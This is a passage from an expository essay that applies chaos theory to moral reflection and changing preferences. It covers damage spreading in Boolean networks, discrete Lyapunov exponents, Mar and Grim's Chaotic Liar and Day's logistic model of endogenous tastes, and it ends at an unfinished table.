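| 5 | 0.0098 | 0.067 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.0095 | 0.256 | 0.382 |
| 15 | 0.0093 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| 20 | 0.0091 | 0.381 | 0.382 |

While y is small, (1 − y)ᴷ is close to 1 − Ky, so y′ is close to Ky/2. With three inputs, the difference at first grows by about half each step. The growth slows as more nodes differ, because a node with several differing inputs can still change only once. It stops where y′ = y, which for K = 3 has the solutions 0 and (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. With two inputs, each difference produces one new difference on average, and the total slowly declines. With one input, the total halves each step. The threshold for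 unbiased rules is therefore K = 2.

If the entries in the tables are 1 with probability p, two of them differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which replaces the one half in the formula. Luque and Solé define the Lyapunov exponent as the average logarithm of the factor by which small damage grows in one step, and they obtain

λ = ln(2p(1 − p)K)

For K = 3 and p = 1/2, the exponent is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If p is 0.9, meaning nine out of ten combinations of inputs lead to a commitment, the exponent is about −0.62 and disagreements die out. Luque and Solé also derive the formula from *Boolean derivatives*, which are 1 where reversing an input would reverse the output and 0 where it would not. These correspond to the stretching factors in an ordinary Lyapunov exponent.

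Rules with a veto also dampen damage. Aldana and colleagues call a rule *canalizing* if one value of one input settles the output by itself, as when someone condemns anything that involves torture. Suppose every commitment has three inputs, one of which has a veto that applies half the time, and the rules are otherwise random. Reversing the input with the veto changes the output half the time. Reversing either of the other inputs changes it only a quarter of the time, because they have no effect while the veto applies. The three probabilities add up to 1, so damage does not grow on average, whereas without vetoes it would grow by half at each step. By this measure, a person with many absolute prohibitions should be less sensitive than one who weighs everything.

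The positive exponent describes average growth, so some single reversals still disappear. With K = 3, a commitment is an input to three others on average, but because the wiring is random, about 5% are inputs to none. Even when a commitment is an input to others, reversing it may not change them. In a large unbiased network, about 42% of single reversals disappear and the rest spread until they reach the plateau.

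### Which commitments influence which

The formula assumes that differences are scattered at random and unrelated to the wiring. This would be true if all the connections and rules were reshuffled after every step, which physicists call the *annealed approximation*. But when a person's commitments change according to a fixed rule, the connections and rules stay the same. Aldana and colleagues give the simplest case where the formula fails, a network with one node that depends only on itself. For K = 1 the formula predicts that a difference will halve at every step, but if the node keeps its value, a reversal lasts forever. A reversal also lasts forever if someone has a hundred commitments and never revises any of them.

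The approximation works well in large networks with random wiring. *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009) compares repeated use of the formula with simulations over several steps and finds good agreement even in fairly small networks. *Criticality in Random Threshold Networks* applies the formula to networks whose nodes add up their inputs and switch on above a threshold, which is closer to how people weigh considerations. In 10,000 random networks of 128 nodes, the average damage one step after reversing a single node was very close to the prediction.

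But these are averages over many networks, and a person has only one. *Introduction to Random Boolean Networks* notes that orderly networks with far more than three inputs per node are easy to find or design. So knowing how many considerations bear on each of Leila's commitments would not be enough to classify her.

Whether damage spreads depends on the pattern of connections as well as their number. Aldana and colleagues compare two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and four inputs per node. In the first, a node's inputs can come from anywhere in the network, while in the second they come from its four neighbours on a square grid. Damage starts to spread when p reaches about 0.146 with random wiring, but only at about 0.27 on the grid. At p = 0.2, damage would therefore spread through the first network and stay confined in the second, even though both have the same number of inputs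 per node and the same kinds of rules. Networks of moral commitments probably fall between the two. Views about eating meat mostly affect other views about animals, while a general principle such as equal concern for everyone can affect views on almost anything.

### An exponent for a finite list of states

Kocarev, Szczepanski and colleagues (2006), in *Discrete Chaos*, define an exponent that doesn't require random rules. They number the states from 0 to M − 1 and consider a rule F that rearranges them, so that no two states have the same successor. They then take every state i, compare its successor with the successor of the next state, and average the logarithms of the distances:

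λ = (1/M) Σ ln |F(i + 1) − F(i)|

The last state has no state after it, so it is compared with the one before it. Since neighbours start at distance 1, the exponent measures how far the rule drives neighbouring states apart in one step, averaged over all the states.

They justify the definition by showing that it approaches the ordinary Lyapunov exponent as a finite system imitates a chaotic one more closely. One example is the tent map, which doubles numbers in the lower half of the range from 0 to 1 and folds the upper half back. Its exponent is ln 2, or 0.6931. A version with 256 states gives 0.6904, and one with 1,000 states gives 0.6925.

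For a single finite system, however, a positive exponent means little. A map that cycles three neighbouring states and leaves the other 997 fixed has an exponent of about 0.0025. Kocarev and colleagues therefore apply the term "discrete chaos" to a family of larger and larger systems whose exponents do not shrink to zero. We can build such a family from the tent map by dividing its range more and more finely. To build one for Leila, we would have to specify how she would reflect with four commitments, then five, then a thousand, and her present rules don't determine that.

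The numbering also misrepresents which states are close. If we read Leila's states as binary numbers, 011 is 3 and 100 is 4, so they count as neighbours although they differ in every commitment. In the moral sense, each of her states has three neighbours, one for each commitment she could reverse, but a state on a line has at most two. Kocarev and colleagues also treat states on a grid, with a choice of distances, and show that a rule's exponent can depend on both the distance and the neighbour chosen.

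Leila's rule is not a rearrangement either, because 001, 100 and 101 all lead to 010. When two neighbouring states have the same successor, the distance after one step is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so one such pair makes the whole average minus infinity. Kocarev and colleagues suggest counting ln 0 as 0. But ln 1 is also 0, so a disagreement that disappears would score the same as one that stays at the smallest possible size. That is a serious fault in a measure of moral reflection, because people often reach the same view from different starting points.

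They also define a version of the exponent that covers s steps at a time. For the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables and an exponent of 0.417, a finite approximation gives 0.30 over one step, between 0.40 and 0.41 over six to fourteen steps, and 0.24 over thirty. One step is too few to show the typical growth, while over thirty steps many pairs of states have moved as far apart as they can. Over enough steps for the rule to return every state to its starting point, the exponent would be exactly zero. An estimate for a finite system is therefore incomplete without the number of steps it covers, and an intermediate number of steps is the most informative.

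### A list that grows without end

Benatti and colleagues let the number of entries go to infinity and replace the usual measure of damage spreading with the exponent that counts how many places the first disagreement moves forward at each step. The usual measure is the limit of the Hamming distance divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps goes to infinity. In a finite network this limit is always zero, because the distance can't exceed N. In an infinite network the distance itself may be infinite, because two states can differ in infinitely many entries.

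To test it, they arranged 1,000 bits in a ring. Each bit's next value depended on its own value and those of its two neighbours, with the same rule everywhere. There are 256 such rules, each numbered by its eight outputs read as a binary number. They started from a random state and ran the rule for a million steps to let any initial settling finish. Then they changed three adjacent bits and tracked the resulting differences.

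Under rules 30, 90 and 167, the edge of the damage moved about one place per step, which gives an exponent of 1. Rule 73 makes a bit 1 if the bit and both its neighbours are 0, or if the bit and exactly one neighbour are 1. Its exponent was 0. The damage formed a complicated pattern but stayed within a region whose size did not depend on the length of the ring, so Benatti and colleagues don't count the rule as chaotic.

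The Hamming distance gave different results. Divided by the number of steps, it showed no clear trend that would separate the rules, and it tended towards zero under rules 90 and 167. Rule 90, which makes a bit 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, shows why. Reversing a single bit produces 64 differences after 63 steps, but one step later all but two have cancelled out, and those two are 64 places to either side of the original reversal. A moral philosopher might care about how many commitments have changed, which the Hamming distance measures, or about how far a change has reached, which the exponent measures.

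When each commitment depends only on its neighbours, reversing one can change at most 2n + 1 of them after n steps, so an exponent of 1 here doesn't mean that the number of disagreements grows exponentially. The exponential growth is only in a distance that gives each place a fixed multiple of the next place's weight. With random wiring, the number of disagreements can grow exponentially, because one commitment may influence others anywhere in the network. In *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata*, Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo (1992) instead base an exponent for rows of bits on Boolean derivatives. They find that random derivatives, used in place of the actual ones, describe the chaotic rules quite well.

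The runs also cover a limited time, although the exponent is defined by an infinite limit. On a ring of 1,000 bits, damage that spreads one place per step in both directions meets on the far side after about 500 steps. Any exponent measured on such a ring describes only those first 500 steps, and extending it further means imagining a longer ring. Moral commitments also don't form an obvious line on which each has two neighbours.

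### Growth that stops

When a difference stops growing, its average growth rate approaches zero over time, as with the disagreement that could double only from one commitment to eight. In the random network with K = 3, an initial difference in 1% of entries grows by a factor of about 38 before it levels off. The average exponent is 0.18 over the first 20 steps but less than 0.004 over 1,000 steps, even though the two states still differ in 38% of their entries.

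Two states that initially differ in half their variables end up at the same plateau. Half is the expected difference between two people whose yes-or-no commitments are independent coin tosses. So after about twenty revisions, someone who differed from Leila in 1 commitment out of 100 is on average as far from her as someone who reflects the same way but whose initial commitments were unrelated to hers. An error about one of her initial commitments therefore makes a prediction of what she would value on reflection as inaccurate, on average, as this way of reflecting permits, even though the exponent has fallen back towards zero.

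As with Ines, knowing the starting point better would delay this result only slightly. A forecaster who was wrong about 1 commitment in 10,000 could predict only eleven or twelve steps further than one who was wrong about 1 in 100. The forecast is still good if Leila stops reflecting before the difference has grown much, but if she goes on for fifty steps, both forecasters do equally badly.

The height of the plateau matters too. If three quarters of the table entries are 1 instead of half, damage with K = 3 still grows at first, by about 12% per step, but levels off when the states differ in about 12% of their entries. Everyone who reflects by those rules ends up agreeing on most things, even though the exponent is positive.

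The separation is also likely to last. According to Aldana and colleagues, the plateau arises because different starting states lead to different cycles. Once two versions of a person have entered separate cycles, they can never reach the same state, because they would then follow the same cycle. In an infinite chaotic system, trajectories that have separated may still come close to each other repeatedly. In a finite network, the two versions may come within one commitment of each other, but they will never agree completely without outside influence.

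## A sentence that rates its own truth

The logistic map was an arbitrary choice of rule for Ines. In *Pattern and Chaos*, Mar and Grim (1991) derived an equally chaotic rule from the meaning of a single sentence. They began with the Liar, "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so anyone who follows the argument alternates between the two.

Mar and Grim asked what happens if truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, so that "It is cold today" might be 0.7 true. They used the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's rule that if a statement is true to degree x, the claim that it is true to degree v is itself true to degree 1 − |v − x|. For example, if a statement is 0.7 true, the claim that it is 0.6 true is 0.9 true.

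The Liar states that its own degree of truth is 0. If we estimate its truth at x, the revised estimate under Rescher's rule is 1 − |0 − x|, or 1 − x. An estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.75 and then 0.25 again, and only 0.5 stays the same. Two estimates that start 0.01 apart remain 0.01 apart, so the Lyapunov exponent is 0.

The *Chaotic Liar* is the sentence "This sentence is as true as it is estimated to be false". If we estimate its truth at x, we estimate its falsehood at 1 − x, and this is the degree the sentence gives itself. Rescher's rule then revises our estimate to

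x′ = 1 − |(1 − x) − x| = 1 − |1 − 2x|

For x up to one half, x′ is 2x, and for larger x it is 2(1 − x). This is the tent map, which Kocarev and colleagues used to test their exponent for finite systems. Both halves of the rule double the gap between two nearby estimates, and the second half also reverses their order. The stretching factor is therefore 2 at every step, except where a path lands exactly on one half, and the exponent is ln 2. *Computing Economic Chaos* (Day and Pavlov, 2004) gives a formula for n steps at once. Its graph has 2ⁿ straight pieces, each covering the whole range from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ.

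Mar and Grim compare starting estimates of 0.314 and 0.3141:

| Step | First estimate | Second estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3140 | 0.3141 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0480 | 0.0512 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.4640 | 0.3616 | 0.1024 |
| 12 | 0.1440 | 0.5536 | 0.4096 |

Even Ines's rule, 4x(1 − x), corresponds to a sentence. Grim (1993) showed in *Self-Reference and Chaos in Fuzzy Logic* that "It is not very false that this sentence is true if it is false" leads to this rule if "very" means squaring a degree of truth.

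But self-reference alone doesn't produce chaos. If a sentence assigns itself half its estimated truth value, Rescher's rule becomes x′ = 1 − x/2, and every estimate converges on 2/3. If sentences can only be true or false, the Chaotic Liar is less paradoxical than the ordinary one. An estimate of 1 leads to 0, and an estimate of 0 stays there, so the sentence is false.

Mar and Grim also used the Chaotic Liar to prove that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary formula defines a chaotic rule. The idea comes from a sentence which states that either its own estimates behave chaotically or it is as true as it is estimated to be false. If its estimates behave chaotically, the sentence is true, so they stay at 1 and are not chaotic. If they don't, only the second half matters, and the sentence behaves chaotically, like the Chaotic Liar. Many particular rules are easy to classify, but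 someone who could write down a person's exact rule of reflection might still be unable to tell whether it was chaotic.

### Rounding the degrees

If degrees of truth come only in tenths, the tent map produces only tenths, because doubling a whole number of tenths gives a whole number of tenths. An estimate of 0.3 leads to 0.6, then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. Every other estimate ends in the same cycle except 0, 0.5 and 1, which end at 0. If degrees of truth come in eighths instead, all nine possible estimates end at 0. For example, 3/8 leads to 6/8, 4/8, 1 and then 0.

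Any rule with finitely many states eventually repeats, but the tent map repeats very quickly. Day and Pavlov ran it on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, which is equivalent to using hundredths, and found three possible endings.

| Degrees come in | Estimates that end at 0 | Estimates that end in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Eighths | 9 | none |
| Tenths | 3 | 8, in a cycle of two |
| Hundredths | 5 | 16 in a cycle of two, 80 in a cycle of ten |

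Each further decimal place makes the longest cycle five times as long. For seven places, *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives a period of 31,250 steps.

The choice of scale also affects whether disagreements last. On a scale of eighths, any two people agree after at most four steps. On a scale of tenths, two people who start at 0.1 and 0.2 enter the same cycle one step apart, and they stay 0.4 apart from the second step on.

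Computers also round, because they store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, and each doubling uses up one digit. Day and Pavlov imagine a machine that keeps four binary digits after the point. In exact arithmetic 0.4 alternates with 0.8, but the machine stores 0.4 as 0.375 and reaches 0. *When Chaos Meets Computers* proves that every path of the tent map ends at 0 in binary arithmetic, even at high precision. In the course slides *Paradox and the Philosophical Computer* (2024), a computed path from 0.314 reaches 0 after about fifty steps. In exact arithmetic it would have entered a cycle of fifty values, none of them 0. Grim had to add a little randomness to the calculation to make his pictures of the Chaotic Liar look more like its true behaviour.

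Mar and Grim left open how much would change if the possible degrees were all the fractions between 0 and 1 instead of all the real numbers. Every path would then end in a cycle, because the rule never increases a fraction's denominator. But the rule would still be sensitive, and would even meet Devaney's definition of chaos, since any part of the range, however short, contains fractions that the rule later sends far apart. So the chaos doesn't strictly need a full continuum of real numbers, but it does need degrees with no smallest step between them. (This concerns the degrees themselves. If someone's degrees were exact and only their reports came in tenths, the chaos would remain.)

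### A principle that grades itself

Suppose Farid holds the maxim that a moral principle deserves as much confidence as he currently lacks in it, which exaggerates the sensible advice to distrust one's certainties. The maxim is itself a moral principle, so it applies to itself. If his confidence in it is 0.7, it implies that his confidence should be 0.3. If he simply adopts each implied figure, he will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3, as someone thinking about the ordinary Liar alternates between true and false.

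To get the Chaotic Liar, Farid must instead grade the maxim on how closely its self-rating matches his actual confidence. The self-rating of 0.3 differs from his confidence of 0.7 by 0.4, so he lowers his confidence to 0.6. The maxim now implies a self-rating of 0.4, which is off by 0.2, so he raises his confidence to 0.8. If he could hold infinitely fine degrees of confidence and kept revising by this rule, his confidence would be chaotic even without new evidence or arithmetic mistakes.

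People probably don't hold degrees of confidence that fine. Grim uses fuzzy logic, a logic of degrees, and notes that it was developed partly because claims such as "p is 0.75 true" seem artificial. The sentences in his basic version can use only phrases like "very true" and "fairly false", and one can regard the numbers as an artefact of the model. If they are, the chaos may be an artefact too.

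Day and Pavlov defend theories that use real numbers, arguing that they can approximate data that come in small units. When they raised the top of the range from 100 to 100.0001, the computed path stayed irregular and after 60,000 steps had covered the range almost evenly. But the approximation is good only if the units are small compared with the range. A person who thinks in tenths has only eleven possible degrees, and even in hundredths the smallest difference can double at most six times, to 0.64. This short burst of rapid divergence might matter to the person, but it wouldn't be chaos.

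Another difficulty is that confidence may not work like truth. In a note crediting the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, Mar and Grim acknowledge that Rescher's rule seems to suit degrees of truth better than probabilities. If Farid knows that his confidence is 0.7, he should regard the claim that it is 0.3 as wrong, not as 0.6 right. If he had judged the maxim's rating of itself as either right or wrong, his confidence would have fallen to 0 at once and stayed there.

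This has a partial answer, since Mar and Grim allow that the numbers could measure accuracy instead of truth, and a rating off by 0.1 is more accurate than one off by 0.8. In *The Philosophical Computer*, a later book by Grim, Mar and St. Denis, the chapter on the Chaotic Liar comes before one on the dynamics of knowledge and reputation. Peter Gibbins, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, suggested that the chaotic sentences mean "possibly less for truth than for belief and reliability". His reading would favour the comparison with Farid.

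But one accurate rating of itself is a poor reason to trust a maxim's ratings of moral principles in general, so Farid would also want to know how accurately it had rated others. Suppose its rating of itself makes up a share s of his assessment, and the rest comes from evidence that doesn't change. The stretching factor is then 2s. If s is less than one half, differences shrink at every step, and his confidence converges to the same value wherever it starts. Chaos is therefore possible only if Farid gives the maxim's rating of itself more weight than all his other evidence about it.

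Mar and Grim's paper contains a similar sentence, which is as true as "If I am true, then P", where P is some other claim. When P is completely false, this sentence is the Chaotic Liar. When P is 0.75 true, a starting estimate of 0.2 settles into alternating between 0.85 and 0.9.

### Whether the sequence is reasoning

Farid could also look for a degree of confidence that needs no revision. At 2/3, the maxim implies 1/3, so the rating is off by 1/3 and his confidence stays at 2/3. The only other stable value is 0. Vezerides and Kehagias (2018), in *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, approach all such sentences this way. They treat a set of sentences about one another's truth as a system of equations, and prove that at least one consistent assignment exists if the degrees of truth form a continuum and the rules of the logic are continuous. They regard the familiar step-by-step argument as only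 one of many ways to search for such an assignment.

If Farid moved only halfway towards each new figure, a confidence of 0.3 would become 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.6625, and converge on 2/3. The maxim doesn't specify whether he should move the full distance. He needs fine degrees of confidence to reach 2/3, because on a scale of tenths the only stable value is 0.

Grim replies to those who look for stable values that a solution may be the wrong thing to seek, since his subject is the instability itself. This is reasonable for a logician studying paradoxes, but less convincing for someone who has to decide how far to act on a principle. That person wants a settled answer and has no reason to prefer a method that never produces one.

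Some philosophers deny that the Liar's truth value really alternates. In their view, each step of the argument uses a different notion of truth, so the later verdicts don't contradict the earlier ones. Grim answers that this is counterintuitive, and cites the logicians Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, who observe that people are inclined to describe the Liar's truth value as flipping back and forth. The Chaotic Liar seems more vulnerable to the objection, because the phrase "estimated to be" works like the word "now". Mar and Grim concede that what such a sentence asserts changes with every new estimate. Grim's later version, "This sentence is true if and only if it is false", avoids the phrase and leads to the same tent map under a standard rule for "if and only if". The objection is harder to avoid for Farid's maxim, because it refers to his current confidence. He could fairly say that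 he had assessed a series of different claims and never changed his mind about any of them.

When two principles rate each other, the order of revision also matters. In Mar and Grim's example, the first sentence is as true as the second, and the second is as true as the first is false. If both start at 1/8 and are revised simultaneously, the first settles at 0 and the second at 1 after seven steps. If the first is revised and its new value is then used to revise the second, the values wander over an intricate pattern for a wide range of starting points. Grim speculates that simultaneous revision suits a God's-eye view, while taking sentences in turn suits beings who can process only one at a time. People are presumably more like those beings, so we need not assume simultaneous revision to get irregular behaviour.

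Grim writes that finite reasoners are usually smart enough, or unprincipled enough, to break out of such a series. He says his sequence describes an idealised reasoner with unlimited time who acts purely on logical principle. That figure is harder to dismiss for philosophers who tie a person's values to what an idealised version of them would conclude. For an ordinary person, the effect is small. If one version of Farid starts at 0.70 and another at 0.71, and both give up after three rounds, they end at 0.40 and 0.32.

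## Preferences that change with what was last chosen

Farid changed his confidence by examining a sentence. Preferences can also change because people act on them, as when someone tires of a food after eating it all week. The economists Benhabib and Day showed in *Rational choice and erratic behaviour* (1981) that such changes can make a person's choices cycle or vary irregularly, even though each choice is the best one by their preferences at the time.

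Day (1982) writes in *Dynamical Systems Theory and Complicated Economic Behavior* that he saw irregular fluctuations in a simple model of an industry in the 1960s, was puzzled by them and dropped the subject. In 1978 a mathematician pointed him to Edward Lorenz's work on weather, and he and Benhabib then found a way to apply Li and Yorke's theorem on chaos to economic models.

### From a choice to the next taste

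The simplest version appears in Day (1986), *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*. Suppose Hana has m pounds a month for concerts and dinners, and a unit of either costs one pound. If she buys c units of concerts and d units of dinners, her satisfaction is

cˣ d¹⁻ˣ

where x, between 0 and 1, is the strength of her taste for concerts. To find her best choice, we replace d with m − c, take the logarithm and set its slope, x/c − (1 − x)/(m − c), to zero. The solution is c = xm, so x is also the share of her budget that she spends on concerts.

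Her purchases then change her taste. Day makes the next x equal to αcd, where α measures how strongly experience affects her. Since c = xm and d = (1 − x)m, this gives

x′ = αm²x(1 − x) = bx(1 − x)

with b = αm². This is the *logistic map*, and at b = 4 it is the rule Ines followed.

The product cd is largest when Hana splits her money evenly. Spending a little more on concerts strengthens her taste for them if they take less than half her budget and weakens it if they take more than half. Day calls this preference reversal. (His paper prints the condition as a slope above or below 1, but the slope, α(m − 2c), changes sign at the even split, so the dividing value should be 0.) The assumption oddly implies that someone who spends nothing on concerts never acquires a taste for them, and that someone who spends everything on them wants none the next month. At b = 4, an even split makes Hana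 want to spend her whole budget on concerts, and at any higher b it would make her want to spend more than that.

### Steady tastes, cycles and chaos

A taste stays the same if x = bx(1 − x), so x is 0 or 1 − 1/b. Close to 1 − 1/b, the rule multiplies a small error by 2 − b each month. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a taste of 1 − 1/b is stable for b between 1 and 3.

| b | What happens to Hana's taste | Example |
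|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | fades to 0 | |
| 1 to 3 | settles at 1 − 1/b | 0.60 at b = 2.5 |
| 3 to 3.45 | alternates between two values | 0.51 and 0.80 at b = 3.2 |
| 3.45 to 3.57 | cycles through 4, 8, 16 or more values | 0.38, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.87 at b = 3.5 |
| 3.57 to 4 | often chaotic, but with stable cycles at some values of b | 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96 at b = 3.83 |

Day counts only values of b from 1 to 2 as habit formation. This is probably because 2 − b is negative when b is between 2 and 3, so Hana's taste lands alternately above and below its final value before it settles, and she returns to choices she had moved away from.

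A cycle of three first appears when b reaches 1 + √8, or about 3.83, so he is wrong that cycles of any length can occur once b exceeds about 3.57. Just above 3.83, almost every starting taste ends in the same cycle of three. Irregular paths still exist, as Li and Yorke's definition of chaos requires, but a randomly chosen starting taste has zero probability of producing one. A value of b above 3.57 therefore does not guarantee sensitive dependence.

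At b = 4 there is no stable cycle. Two versions of Hana who start at 0.300 and 0.301 follow the same paths as the two versions of Ines:

| Month | First share | Second share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

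The gap grows unevenly, unlike the gap under the tent map. The stretching factor is 4|1 − 2x|, which is close to 4 when Hana spends nearly everything on one good and close to 0 when she splits her money evenly. Both versions are near an even split in month two, so the gap shrinks to 0.0012 in month three before it grows again. The exponent of ln 2 is an average over the months when the gap grows and the months when it shrinks.

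### What a yes-or-no record hides

Suppose a friend knows only whether Hana spent more than half her budget on concerts each month. At b = 4, this record looks like a series of fair coin tosses, although Hana follows a fixed rule.

A change of scale turned Ines's rule into the doubling map, and a similar one, x = sin²(πu/2) with u between 0 and 1, turns Hana's into the tent map. Concerts take more than half the budget exactly when u is above one half. The tent map stretches each half of the range evenly over the whole range. If u is equally likely to be anywhere, the friend is therefore equally likely to record "high" or "low", and in either case next month's u is again equally likely to be anywhere. Knowing the current entry, or all the earlier ones, doesn't help to predict the next. For almost every starting taste, any given run of n entries turns up with a frequency of 1/2ⁿ in the long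 run, as it would with a fair coin, so no statistical test of the entries alone can reveal the rule. (There are exceptions, such as a starting taste of 0.75, which never changes.)

The friend could discover the rule at once from the exact shares, because plotting each month's share against the next month's puts every point on a single curve. The shares also cluster near the extremes, with about 41% below one tenth or above nine tenths. The yes-or-no record does not preserve the curve or the clustering.

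The resemblance to a coin depends on b being 4. At b = 3.8, Hana's share eventually stays between 0.18 and 0.95, and from then on she never has two low months in a row. The friend could notice that pattern without knowing anything about her tastes.

A friend who mistakes Hana's record for her state might wrongly conclude that she chooses partly by chance. When Hana starts from 0.300, her record begins low, high, high, high, low, as Ines's does. If "high" were her whole state, the same state would be followed sometimes by "high" and sometimes by "low". But the high months had shares of 0.84, 0.54 and 0.99, which are three different states. The friend might also wrongly rule out sensitive dependence because the record has only two values, although Hana's taste can take infinitely many.

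Rounding has a different effect when the rounded number affects Hana's next taste, as her purchases do but her friend's notes don't. Suppose tickets and dinners cost the same and Hana can afford exactly ten items a month. If she buys three tickets, her next taste is 0.84, so she buys eight. Her taste then falls to 0.64 and she buys six, then ten, then none, and she never buys another ticket. Whatever number she starts with, she reaches zero within four months. Her taste can still be a number like 0.84, but it depends only on how many tickets she bought last month, and there are only eleven possible numbers.

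The same question arises for moral judgments, which people usually report as yes or no. Someone asked in a survey whether eating meat is wrong may have a degree of concern for animals and say yes whenever it exceeds some level. Her discrete answers don't show that her concern is discrete, so they don't rule out sensitive dependence. It would be different if answering changed what she thought, for example if she said publicly that eating meat is wrong and from then on treated the matter as settled, whatever her degree of concern had been. Her answer would then help determine her next state.

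Records of whole populations can hide even more. If a thousand people followed Hana's rule at b = 4 from unrelated starting tastes, about half would favour concerts in any month, so a poll would show almost no change. In *Comment*, a response to Day's note, Ysander (1986) suggests that the real puzzle may be why total demand looks so stable, rather than why individual consumers are unstable.

### Whether values could change like this

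At b = 4, Hana's tastes never settle, even though her income and prices never change, she learns nothing new, and every month she buys exactly what she likes best. This is an awkward case for the view that a person's real values are the ones they would reach by continuing to revise them, because each of her revisions is sensible by her standards at the time, yet she never reaches a final taste.

Day uses an example about holidays to answer the objection that it is irrational to ignore how today's choice will affect tomorrow's taste. A person who can afford either skiing or the seaside most enjoys whichever they didn't do last time. If they foresee this and plan an endless series of holidays, the best plan is to alternate, so a rational planner need not settle on one choice. But this defends only a cycle of two. In the chaotic case, a planner would have to work out how each purchase affects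 tastes many months ahead, and Day thinks that people with limited memory and inexact arithmetic can't do so even in principle. *Periodic and aperiodic consumer behavior*, a 1987 paper on the same kind of model, also concentrates on stable cycles when discussing whether such a consumer is rational.

Chaos also requires a very strong reaction. Suppose that at b = 4 Hana's taste moves only a fraction k of the way towards the value the rule gives. Her taste then behaves like the logistic map with b = 1 + 3k. It settles at 0.75 if k is no more than two thirds, and it can be chaotic only if k is above about 0.86. Even near the threshold of chaos, at b = 3.6, the share spent on concerts swings between about 0.32 and 0.90. Friends would notice if someone's concern for strangers changed this much, so the model is a poor guide to values that drift slowly.

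The range is narrower still in terms of income, because b depends on the square of m. With α fixed, Hana's taste is steady and above zero if her income is between 50% and 87% of the level at which b reaches 4. It cycles from there up to about 94%, and chaos is possible only above that. Day concludes that, roughly, the poor repeat themselves, the middle class vary predictably and the rich never repeat themselves. Ysander finds it far-fetched to assume that people's psychology doesn't depend on their income. If Hana's taste responded to the shares of her income she spent instead of the amounts, b wouldn't depend on income at all.

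Ysander lists other reasons why people might seem to reverse their preferences. They may be trying things out to find out how good they are, following a fashion until it becomes common, or entering a new stage of life. Similarly, someone who takes up a moral cause and then abandons it may have learned something about it, copied friends or had children. Boredom like Hana's is perhaps the least interesting explanation for a philosopher, because being bored with her old values gives Hana no reason to think her new ones are better.

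Choices can be irregular even when tastes don't change. *Endogenous Reactivity in a Dynamic Model of Consumer's Choice* (Naimzada and Tramontana, 2012) models a consumer with fixed tastes who knows only whether buying a little more of a good would be an improvement, and adjusts by trial and error. With one set of prices and reactions, the choices settle if the good has a weight of 0.58 in the consumer's satisfaction and become chaotic if the weight is 0.91. The chaos disappears if the consumer reacts less strongly as they approach the best choice. A person who believes that there are correct moral answers could take this as advice to make smaller revisions as they get closer to them. Hana's case is harder because nothing identifies 0.75 as the correct taste for concerts.

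### Later models and the missing data

Later papers have mostly made the model more complicated. *A dynamic model of adaptive consumers with endogenous unimodal preferences* (Bischi and Tramontana, 2022) combines trial and error with a taste that grows with moderate consumption and declines with heavy consumption. Several stable outcomes can then coexist, and the starting point determines which one the consumer reaches, as it did for Tomas. *Emergence of complex social behaviors from the canonical consumption model* (Cavalli, Naimzada and Pireddu) lets different kinds of consumers influence one another.

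Interaction can also produce chaos on its own. In one of Day's examples, tastes and prices each settle if the other is fixed, but can fluctuate chaotically when both adjust. *Endogenous preferences in a dynamic Cournot duopoly* reports a similar effect when consumers of the kind Benhabib and Day describe buy from two competing firms. Two people who would each reach stable values alone might therefore not do so if they kept responding to each other.

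No one seems to have published an attempt to fit the chaotic model to people's actual choices. Day cites studies of Canadian spending and of individual households which found that past consumption affects present demand, but he says such work can't show whether tastes settle, cycle or wander. Because people so obviously seek variety, he rejects the idea that their tastes settle, but alternating between two holidays or choosing at random would also produce variety. Psychologists have sometimes found that people like a thing more as they encounter it more often, up to a point, and then like it less. That supports the general shape of the rule, but not the steepness that chaos requires.

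Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Preference Discovery* describes experiments in which people who choose repeatedly make fewer errors and can converge on the right value for an item. In the clearest of these experiments, the experimenters had set the value, so participants were learning a fixed fact, and the results couldn't show whether choosing something changes how much a person wants it. The longer-term studies the paper cites find some stability in preferences and some dependence on circumstances.

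A direct test would need exact monthly spending shares from someone whose income and prices stayed constant. Two months would be enough to calculate b, and every later month would test the rule. For example, if Hana spent 30% on concerts and then 84%, b would be 4 and she should spend about 54% in the third month.

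## Telling sensitive dependence from noise and from ignorance

Hana's rule would be easy to test because her state is one number that she could write down every month. A moral outlook has many parts, and an observer sees only some of them. Suppose Vera and Paul give identical answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions and then start a reading group together. They read the same essays each month and answer the same questions again after each meeting. Three years later they disagree on 30 of the questions.

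Sensitive dependence would explain this by *amplification*. Vera and Paul held their views with slightly different strengths, and each round of reflection multiplied the difference until it changed their answers. There are at least three other explanations. One is *noise*, meaning random influences along the way, such as moods and chance remarks. Another is a *hidden difference*. Paul may have believed all along that fish feel no pain, which the questionnaire didn't ask about. That belief would have started to affect his answers when the group read about fishing, even though it was no further from Vera's than before. A third is a *fork*. Vera and Paul may have started on opposite sides of a tipping point, as Tomas's weights of 0.499 and 0.501 did.

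### What each explanation predicts

An *exact rerun* repeats the process from the same state under the same conditions. If we could rerun Paul's three years exactly, only noise could make him end with different views. The rerun would have to restore his belief about fish as well as his 100 answers. An experimenter who recruited someone else with the same answers might mistake a hidden difference between the two people for noise.

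| Explanation | Exact rerun | Rerun after a minimal change | Growth of the gap | Better knowledge of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
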